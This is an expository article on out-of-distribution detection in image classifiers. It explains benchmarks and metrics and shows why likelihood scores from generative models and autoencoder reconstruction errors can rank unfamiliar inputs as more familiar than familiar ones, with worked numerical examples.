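# Reconstruction-trajectory methods for out-of-distribution detection in neural networks, and where they fail

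## What out-of-distribution detection asks and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a neural network comes from a different source than the network's training data. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a truck as a cat or a dog, because it has no third option. A detector runs alongside the network and flags such inputs. Inputs from the training source are called in-distribution (ID), or familiar, and all others are called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomaly detection, a related problem, back to 1969.

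Reconstruction-trajectory methods are one family of such detectors. They use a generative model, which has learned to produce data resembling its training set. They apply this model to an input many times, or at many levels of added noise, and compute a score from the resulting sequence. Two older signals, likelihood and the error of a single reconstruction, are natural baselines for these methods.

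### The problem as a test

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the problem using two distributions over images, P and Q. The network is trained on samples of P. At test time, images come from a mixture of P and Q, and the detector has to tell from each image alone which distribution it came from. This would be ordinary binary classification if samples of Q were available, but in most applications they aren't. Liang and colleagues did use some, holding out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to tune their detector. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) works in the stricter setting, where only unlabelled samples of P are available. The problem then takes the form of a one-sided statistical test, in which the null hypothesis is that the input came from P and the alternative is that it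 came from anywhere else.

The usual argument against training a classifier on collected unfamiliar data is that it does well on the kind of unfamiliar data in its training set but fails on other kinds, because the set of possible unfamiliar inputs is endless (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes). Most detectors instead compute a detection score s(x), where a higher number means more unfamiliar, and flag the input if s(x) reaches a threshold λ. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) Familiar data alone are enough to set λ, for instance at the value that 95% of familiar inputs stay below.

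The phrase "a different source" needs a definition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. A distribution Q is out-of-distribution with respect to a distribution P if, for every fraction δ below one, some region holds more than δ of Q's probability and a vanishing amount of P's. This is strict enough that two overlapping bell curves fail it however far apart their centres are. The definition also applies to pairs of input and label, so a car image labelled "car" has probability zero in a dataset of labelled animals. A detector receives only the image, and researchers still dispute whether this is the right task for it.

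A deployed system needs such a test because a network's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an example from a 2025 experiment by Borszukovszki and colleagues. They showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto, asked where it was taken, and repeated the question with increasingly blurred versions. Claude named the bridge in the sharp photograph, gave only "Kyoto, Japan" as the blur grew, and under heavy blur placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% throughout and did not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A self-driving system should hand control back to the driver at the equivalent moment. For software agents, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) also covers faulty sensors and changes in how the environment responds.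 Agents add a complication because their own actions help determine their next inputs.

### Kinds of shift

The blurred bridge raises the question of what should count as unfamiliar. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes shifts along two independent axes, semantic and covariate. Semantic shift means new categories, as when a vision system that has no class for bicycles encounters one. Covariate shift means that the categories stay the same but something else about the images changes, as when the same system runs at night. A change of style or sensor is a covariate shift. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier that learned from photographs of dogs and then receives drawings of dogs. Corruption such as blur or noise is also a covariate shift, but unlike a change of style, it destroys information, and when it is severe enough the picture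 no longer determines the right answer.

Researchers usually test detectors only for semantic shift. On this view, a blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues put it, and a good classifier should label it as one. Yang and colleagues agree for ordinary classification, but argue that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, a model should decline any image that departs from its training data in any way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which works with diffusion trajectories, treats each type of corruption as a separate family because the right remedy differs between families.

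What a benchmark counts as out-of-distribution matters a good deal for detectors built on generative models. A model trained on unlabelled images has no information about which differences between images are differences of class. Its detection score may therefore respond as strongly to a new camera as to a new kind of object, and the benchmark determines whether that response is a success or a false alarm.

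### The datasets, near and far

Most of the experiments use a handful of public image collections, with one as the familiar data and another as the unfamiliar. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and Textures contains photographs of surface patterns. ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, and the order matters. Javid and colleagues use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA each as the familiar set against the other three, which makes twelve pairs.

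Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the familiar data, are much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) as near, because they too show specific objects, and SVHN and Textures as far. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures distances between datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model of images and text, and groups the datasets with a clustering algorithm. This method also places CIFAR-100 near CIFAR-10 and Textures far from it.

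The near-OOD and far-OOD labels are less reliable for ImageNet. Its thousand categories are so varied that Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning, so "near" means little more than "hard". By that rule iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is far-OOD, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD. An average over "near-OOD datasets" therefore means little without a list of the datasets.

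### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives the following scores to five familiar images from CIFAR-10 and five unfamiliar ones from SVHN.

| Source | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| SVHN (unfamiliar) | 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. In this example, the five house numbers and five CIFAR images form 25 pairs. The house numbers at 9, 10 and 12 outscore all five CIFAR images, which puts 15 pairs in the right order. Those at 5 and 7 each outscore all but the one at 8, which adds eight more pairs. The total is 23 of 25, so AUROC is 0.92. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5.

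FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower values are better. With only five familiar images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 8. The detector then also accepts the house numbers that score 5 and 7, which gives an FPR95 of 40%.

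FPR95 is far more sensitive than AUROC to a few awkward familiar inputs. Moving the CIFAR image at 8 down to 6 raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 and halves FPR95 to 20%. The same thing happens in real results. Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on crops from Tiny ImageNet. The simplest detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.953 but still accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images. Their method raised AUROC only slightly, to 0.991, but cut the accepted share to 4.3%.

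Papers differ on which inputs they call positive. Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positives, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), while Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar ones. The choice doesn't change AUROC, but under the second convention a false positive is a familiar input that the detector rejects, and the 95% refers to unfamiliar inputs caught. The false positive rate in the example is then 20% instead of 40%. Under either convention, these metrics don't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every real one.

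An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order more often than not. If the two rows of the table were swapped, so that the house numbers got the low scores, AUROC would be 2/25, or 0.08. The scores would still separate the two sets quite well, and reversing their sign would recover an AUROC of 0.92, but nobody can know to do this without samples of the unfamiliar data. A reversal that helps on one pair of datasets can also hurt on another. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, the trajectory detector DiffPath scores 0.964 on CelebA against SVHN and 0.328 on SVHN against CelebA. Reversing its sign would raise the second figure to 0.672 but lower the first to 0.036.

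### The models behind the scores

All these methods treat an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an input x into a latent code, usually much shorter than x, and the decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction r(x). Training adjusts both to make the squared distance ‖x − r(x)‖² small on familiar data. A plain autoencoder assigns no probability to anything. The variational autoencoder adds one: its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over codes z, and its decoder outputs a distribution p(x|z) over images. Training then maximises the right-hand side of

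log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises code distributions that differ from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The model gives a lower bound on log p(x), whose exact value cannot be computed.

A normalizing flow does give the exact value, as Lu (2026), in the textbook *Generative Models*, notes. It is an invertible network f that maps images to Gaussian noise of the same dimension, and

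log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output of f changes when x changes slightly. Its determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually corrupts data until only noise remains, and a learned process that reverses it. The learned process uses a denoiser D. In training, Gaussian noise ε, scaled by a noise level σ, is added to a clean image x to give y = x + σε, and D learns to recover x from y and σ with the least squared error. One network handles every noise level, from faint noise to noise that hides almost all of x. Many papers also shrink the image as they add noise, or train the network to predict ε instead of x. These changes don't alter the underlying method, since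 either prediction can be computed from the other using y and σ.

### The score function and Tweedie's formula

The score function is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p(x). At each point x in image space, it is a vector pointing in the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the detection score s(x).

Tweedie's formula connects it to denoising. Let p_σ be the density of the noisy images y. The denoiser with the least squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability, and the formula states that

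E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

The formula ∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ² follows from differentiating the density of the noisy data, p_σ(y), which is the integral of p(x) times a Gaussian in y centred at x. Differentiating with respect to y multiplies the integrand by (x − y)/σ², and dividing the result by p_σ(y) turns the integral into an average over clean images given y. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) presents the formula in this form. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which cites work from 1956 for the result, interprets it to mean that the best denoiser takes one step uphill on the log-density of the noisy data.

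Suppose the clean data are one-dimensional and follow a standard Gaussian, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1. The noisy data then have variance 2, and their score function at y is −y/2. The best denoiser adds this score to y, so for y = 2 it returns 1, a correction of size 1. For y = 10, far outside the range of typical data, it returns 5, a correction of size 5.

That growth makes denoising attractive for detection, but the correction measures the slope of the log-density, not its height. The slope can be zero in a valley between two peaks as well as on top of one. The formula also holds exactly only for the ideal denoiser. Training fits D on noisy versions of familiar images, so its output on inputs far from them depends on how the network extrapolates.

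### Three signals

Likelihood is the most direct detection signal from a generative model, and the detection score is −log p(x). Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation the best possible method in theory, but in practice deep generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data.

Reconstruction error, ‖x − r(x)‖², does not require estimating a probability density. It relies on two assumptions, which Salehi and colleagues state for autoencoders. The first is that the model reconstructs new in-distribution inputs as precisely as its training data, and the second is that it reconstructs out-of-distribution inputs less precisely. The second assumption is weaker because a flexible enough autoencoder can accurately reconstruct kinds of input absent from its training set.

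The third signal is the trajectory, which can be obtained in several ways. One is to feed an autoencoder's reconstruction back in repeatedly and record r(x), r(r(x)) and so on. Another is to add noise to the input at a series of levels and reconstruct from each. A third is to follow the deterministic curve along which a diffusion model carries the input to pure noise. A detector can score how far the trajectory travels, how quickly it settles, where it ends or how sharply it bends. These scores may separate inputs that have the same error after one pass but differ over the following steps, though they require more runs of the network for every input.

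## Likelihood scores and why they can rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar

The natural rule for a likelihood detector is to flag inputs with low log p(x), as Christopher Bishop proposed for neural networks in 1994. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it on familiar images during training lowers it somewhere else, but not necessarily on the images the detector will later have to reject.

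### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and compared its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in the image, so fewer bits mean higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). The whole SVHN histogram is shifted toward higher likelihoods, so a few odd images don't account for the difference.

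Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, also gave higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST (1.833 bits, against 2.958 for the clothing). A model trained on CelebA faces gave higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN. However, a model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, also ranked the unfamiliar images above the familiar ones, so the effect is not limited to flows. Averaging five Glow models did not correct the order, and stopping training early would not have helped because the order was wrong throughout. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

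Diffusion models generate much better pictures than Glow, but their likelihoods can also rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024), which introduced DiffPath, scored images with the likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC against SVHN was 0.091, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. The looseness of the bound doesn't explain this. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) computed a near-exact likelihood from the deterministic path between image and noise, and SVHN images still received higher likelihoods.

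The reversal can occur without a neural network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, worse than the 0.16 of a deep autoregressive model.

### A Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions

If a plain Gaussian can reverse, it can also show how the reversal works. Let the familiar distribution P be N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image. Let the unfamiliar distribution Q be N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same centre but half the standard deviation in every dimension. Suppose that the model is perfect, so that it gives exactly the density of P:

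log p(x) = −(3072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

The average of ‖x‖² is 3,072 for samples of P and 768 for samples of Q. The last term therefore averages −1,536 for familiar samples and −384 for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar samples average 1,152 nats more log-density. Among familiar samples, log p(x) has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. Practically every unfamiliar sample has a higher log-density than practically every familiar one, and the AUROC is zero to many decimal places.

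Yet the two distributions are easy to tell apart. Samples of P lie in a thin shell about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, give or take 0.7, while samples of Q lie in a thin shell about 27.7 from it.

The density of P is highest at the origin, but its samples almost never land near there, because probability is density times volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, a loss of 2,129 nats. Log density rises by only 1,152 nats, so the inner region has a probability of roughly e^−977 under P.

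Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log-density to second order around a mean shared by two datasets. To this order, the difference in the datasets' average log-likelihood is half the curvature of log p times the difference in variance, summed over dimensions. This is exact for the two Gaussians: ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) × 3,072 = 1,152. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar mean pixel values, and SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels, so SVHN should get the higher likelihood. They describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. To test the effect of variance, they shrank it by moving pixels towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

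Their derivation covers only flows that stretch volume by the same factor everywhere. In the ordinary Glow model, the density of the latent code was slightly lower for SVHN, and the Jacobian term produced the reversal. But the reversal also occurred in a constant-volume version they trained to remove the influence of that term.

### Typical sets, small volumes and entropy

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the reversal to the rule rather than the model. A distribution's typical set consists of the points whose −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy. Nearly all samples fall in this set, but the points of highest density may lie outside it. For P, the typical set is the outer shell. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though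 it gives them higher density than its training images. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) attribute the reversal to regions of small volume, which can hold very little probability even when their density is high.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to data from any distribution Q:

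E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly p fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, roughly how varied its data are. A poor fit lowers the average log-likelihood, but low entropy raises it. In the Gaussian example, the poor fit lowers Q's average log-likelihood by 977 nats, but Q's entropy is 2,129 nats lower than P's, so Q's average ends up 1,152 nats higher than P's, the same difference as before. For these Gaussians, the explanations based on typicality, volume and entropy therefore describe the same calculation.

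The entropy account also explains why the reversal runs in one direction, from varied data to simple data, and why flat-coloured images score so highly. But entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer CIFAR-10's higher entropy from how complex its images look. Their identity also covers only averages, so they use Chebyshev's inequality to extend it to individual images. If the average gap is μ and the variance of the difference between two random images is σ², the reversal affects at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. That bound is 99.9% for the Gaussians, but it is weak when the likelihoods within each dataset vary as much as the averages differ.

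### Local detail in images

Serrà and colleagues (2020) propose a more concrete cause, that simple images get high likelihood. A lossless compressor built on the model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store x, so a higher likelihood means a shorter code. A smooth crop of a house number needs few bits under almost any reasonable image model, whatever images the model was trained on.

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compares two autoregressive models trained on CIFAR-10, a full model and a local one that predicts each pixel only from neighbours up to three pixels away. The local model's samples have consistent textures but depict nothing recognisable. On CIFAR-10 test images, the full model needed 3.12 bits per dimension and the local model 3.25. Both needed only 2.13 on SVHN, which means they assigned higher likelihood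 to the dataset they were not trained on.

What the full model had learned beyond local texture therefore improved its likelihood score by 0.13 bits on familiar images and not at all on house numbers. The gap between the two datasets' scores is about one bit. Likelihood contains some information about what a picture shows, but differences in smoothness affect it much more.

Simplicity can't fully explain why unfamiliar inputs rank as more familiar, however. Wang and colleagues built a test from synthetic images in which the unfamiliar ones were slightly harder to compress than the familiar ones. A score that corrects for complexity failed on this test because it relies on unfamiliar images being easier to compress.

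### Is the model wrong?

All of these accounts allow the model to be accurate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue instead that the model is probably inaccurate and that the reversal comes from estimation error. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's presentation, this argument depends on whether the two distributions overlap. In the Gaussian example, P gives every point some density. But if the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never yield a cropped house number, the true density at house numbers is zero. A perfect model would then give them a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and no entropy term could compensate for that. Real models give them finite log-likelihoods, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

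The true density of real photographs is unknown, so Wang and colleagues made a dataset whose density they could calculate, at least as a bound. They drew 80,000 samples from a variational autoencoder and trained new models on them. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's latent code to zero, which moves the images towards the centre, where the true density should be higher. An accurate model should therefore assign these outliers a higher density than the familiar images. Energy-based models had sometimes ranked real outliers "correctly" in earlier work, but the densities that one such model assigned to the two groups here overlapped far more than the true densities. So a model that ranks outliers in the intuitive order isn't necessarily more accurate. A few tens of thousands of images provide little information about the density far away from them, and the network's architecture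 largely determines what it outputs there.

A designer can change the prior, the distribution of the latent codes. A continuous invertible map can't turn a single Gaussian into two separate clusters of images without leaving some density between them, where unfamiliar images may land. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained models on the trousers and sneakers of Fashion-MNIST and gave each class its own Gaussian, far from the other. For the variational autoencoder, the average −log p(x) of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 nats, and the model no longer rated them as more likely than the clothing. On CIFAR-10 they had to restrict training to one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, and even then the change had only a limited effect on Glow's likelihoods for SVHN. Changing the prior can therefore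 help, but this remedy depends on well-separated data.

### Why a perfect density isn't enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection, that the ranking by density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. For example, a quantity x ≥ 0 with density e^−x has density 0.61 at x = 0.5 and 0.14 at x = 2, so the rule flags x = 2 first. The same quantity can be recorded as y = (1 − e^−2x)/2 without losing information, because different values of x give different values of y. The density of y is the density of x divided by the slope of the new scale, e^−2x, which gives e^x. The two points now have densities 1.65 and 7.39, so the ranking is reversed even though both densities are exact and the inputs are the same.

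Rescaling or rotating the data multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. A nonlinear change of coordinates can change the ranking, and there is no particular reason to treat pixel values as the correct coordinates.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for low density to identify unfamiliar inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio q(x)/p(x) of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one. If q is constant, this ratio ranks inputs exactly as 1/p(x) does, so likelihood is optimal. But data that are uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another. Using pixel likelihood as a score therefore amounts to assuming that unfamiliar images are spread evenly over pixel space, like television static, which is not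 true of images of house numbers.

### Repairs and where they stop working

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the result is too far above or below the training average. The threshold comes from resampled batches of held-out familiar data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging 1% of familiar batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When they trained Glow on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value, so any test of this kind would be unable to separate them.

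Likelihood ratios take a different route and subtract the log-likelihood under a second, reference model r:

s(x) = log r(x) − log p(x).

The troublesome entropy H(Q) appears in the average of both terms and cancels, as does the factor that a change of coordinates introduces. The average score is then KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(Q ‖ r), which is high for data that the reference fits better than the main model does. Choosing a reference therefore means guessing what the unfamiliar data will be like.

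Ren and colleagues (2019) train the reference model on randomly perturbed familiar images, so that it captures mostly background. Zhang and colleagues use their local model as the reference. This helps on CIFAR-10 against SVHN because, as the bit counts above show, only the familiar images gain from the full model. Their ratio stops being informative if the local window grows too large, because the two models become the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that these ratio methods work poorly with variational autoencoders.

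The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues is a likelihood ratio that uses an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, as the reference model. Wang and colleagues compared it with a two-sided likelihood score, which is a single-image relative of the typicality test, and with a test of their own. Their test uses an autoregressive model to predict each colour value from the ones before it, subtracts the prediction, and measures how correlated the residuals are. If the model has captured the image's structure, the residuals should look like white noise. The AUROCs below all come from deep autoregressive models. In the last column, the unfamiliar set contains only CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10.

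| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Complexity correction | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| White-noise test | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The complexity correction fixes the ranking for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but leaves it reversed for Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10. It can also reverse a correct ranking. With one variational autoencoder, it lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.64 to 0.39. The two-sided score is less accurate on CelebA than plain likelihood, which already ranked the inputs correctly.

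No score in the table does well on the CIFAR-100 subset, where the images come from the same source and differ mainly in what they show, although the white-noise test did reach 0.84 there with a variational autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a white-noise test with a purely linear model scored 0.95, better than the deep version. A repair that works on that pair may therefore be detecting only a difference in texture.

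Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe density-of-states estimation, a method by Morningstar and colleagues, as computing one or more statistics of a trained generative model, fitting a simple density to their values on familiar data, and flagging inputs whose values are improbable. The method can therefore flag inputs whose values are unusually high as well as those whose values are unusually low. With likelihood as the only statistic, it can detect images of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 model, because their likelihoods are unusually high. But it needs another statistic to separate faces from CIFAR images under the CelebA model, because their likelihoods coincide. Heng and colleagues apply the same fitting step to measurements of a diffusion path.

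### Likelihood on learned features

Likelihood may work better as a score when it is computed on a trained network's features instead of on pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier and used its likelihood as the score. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.933, compared with the 0.091 that Heng and colleagues got from pixels. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.873, slightly below the 0.906 of a much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training examples in the same feature space.

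With a 200-class version of ImageNet as the familiar data, the near-OOD average fell to 0.522, hardly better than chance. A Gaussian that treats every feature as independent scored 0.709 on the same features, so the coordinates can't be the only problem here. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar method on the full ImageNet with several encoders, the networks that supply the features. With a ViT, a transformer trained on labelled images, likelihood averaged 0.952 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.925 for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours did better with all five other supervised encoders. The ViT had also trained on ImageNet-21K, which is far broader than the familiar data and may have included some of the "unfamiliar" categories.

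Likelihood can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar when it is computed on an encoder's features instead of pixels. MAE and DINO are encoders with the same architecture, trained without labels on the same ImageNet photographs. Likelihood averaged 0.872 on DINO's features but 0.638 on MAE's, and on MAE's features it ranked iNaturalist photographs as more familiar than ImageNet's (0.414). MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which may keep its features closer to pixel detail. In a medical test where healthy tissue was the familiar data and tumours were the unfamiliar data, likelihood scored 0.894 on features from an encoder trained on pathology slides and 0.613 on DINO's.

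## Single-pass reconstruction error and why unfamiliar inputs can be reconstructed well

The reconstruction error ‖x − r(x)‖² is a useful detection score only if a model trained on familiar data reconstructs such data more accurately than other data. Mittag and colleagues credit Sakurada and Yairi (2014) with early evidence for this premise.

The usual argument for the premise relies on the bottleneck, the narrow layer that holds the latent code. A code of 64 numbers cannot store the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, so the encoder has to keep what varies among the training images, and the decoder has to fill in the rest from their regularities. Kent (2021), in *DOODLER*, gives the example of an aeroplane shown to an autoencoder trained on photographs of dogs. The code may have room for fur length and ear size but not for a jet engine, so the decoder produces a strange dog, which differs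 greatly from the aeroplane. If the code were as long as the input, the network could learn to copy any image, including the aeroplane.

The premise works well enough in some applications. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) describes ten autoencoders that reconstruct the spectra of stars. Their errors span about two orders of magnitude, and a star becomes a candidate anomaly if several of the models reconstruct it badly. Requiring several models to agree guards against the quirks of a single training run, but the method still misses any unusual star that all ten reconstruct well. Astronomers looking for interesting objects can tolerate such misses, but they are unacceptable in a safety monitor.

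### Exact reconstruction far from the data

A linear autoencoder shows why a narrow bottleneck isn't enough. Principal component analysis finds the d orthogonal directions along which centred training data vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, the encoder computes the code Vᵀx and the decoder multiplies it by V, so

r(x) = VVᵀx.

A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum finds the same subspace, though it may use different coordinates there. Any input in the subspace has the form a = Vc. Because the columns of V are orthonormal, VᵀV is the identity, so r(a) = VVᵀVc = Vc = a, and the error is zero however large c is. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on work from 1988 to show that an input can lie arbitrarily far from every training point and still have zero error.

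For example, suppose the familiar data are points in the plane scattered closely around the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the code is a single number, the position along the diagonal. The autoencoder reproduces (100, 100) exactly but maps (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. The detector therefore rates (100, 100) as more familiar than every training point not exactly on the diagonal, because its score depends only on distance from the line. With a narrower bottleneck, the subspace would have fewer dimensions but would still extend to infinity.

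Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each region where the same units are active. Bouman and Heskes argue that units often stop switching on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network extrapolates linearly, as a linear autoencoder does. They trained small ReLU autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and found a region of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied.

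Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly prevented this. But when the training data formed two separate clusters, the sigmoid network also reconstructed points in a band between them better than many of the training points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

### What trained autoencoders reconstruct

Bouman and Heskes looked for the same failure in images by training a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST. They searched a grid of codes, decoding each one and measuring how well the network reconstructed the resulting image. One code, far from those of the training digits, produced an image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any familiar image was 8.47. The image produced from this code shares some strokes with the digits but isn't recognisable as any of them. With the digits 0 and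 1, the search found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for familiar images.

The network here encodes each image as only two numbers, which rules out the explanation some researchers give for good reconstruction of anomalies, that the bottleneck is so wide that the network learns to copy its input. But the search was for the worst case among images that the decoder had produced, so it gives little evidence of how often such images occur in use. One suspicious region contained only slanted 1s, which are familiar. The failure also depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and in some runs the region of low error disappeared in one epoch and came back in the next. With familiar data alone, a developer cannot tell whether a given network will fail on future inputs. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such images before using a network.

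A detector that also flagged errors that are too small would flag an error of 0.014. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) uses this two-sided rule for maps of how gravity distorts images of distant galaxies. Like the typicality test for likelihood, the rule fails when unfamiliar inputs have errors in the middle of the familiar range.

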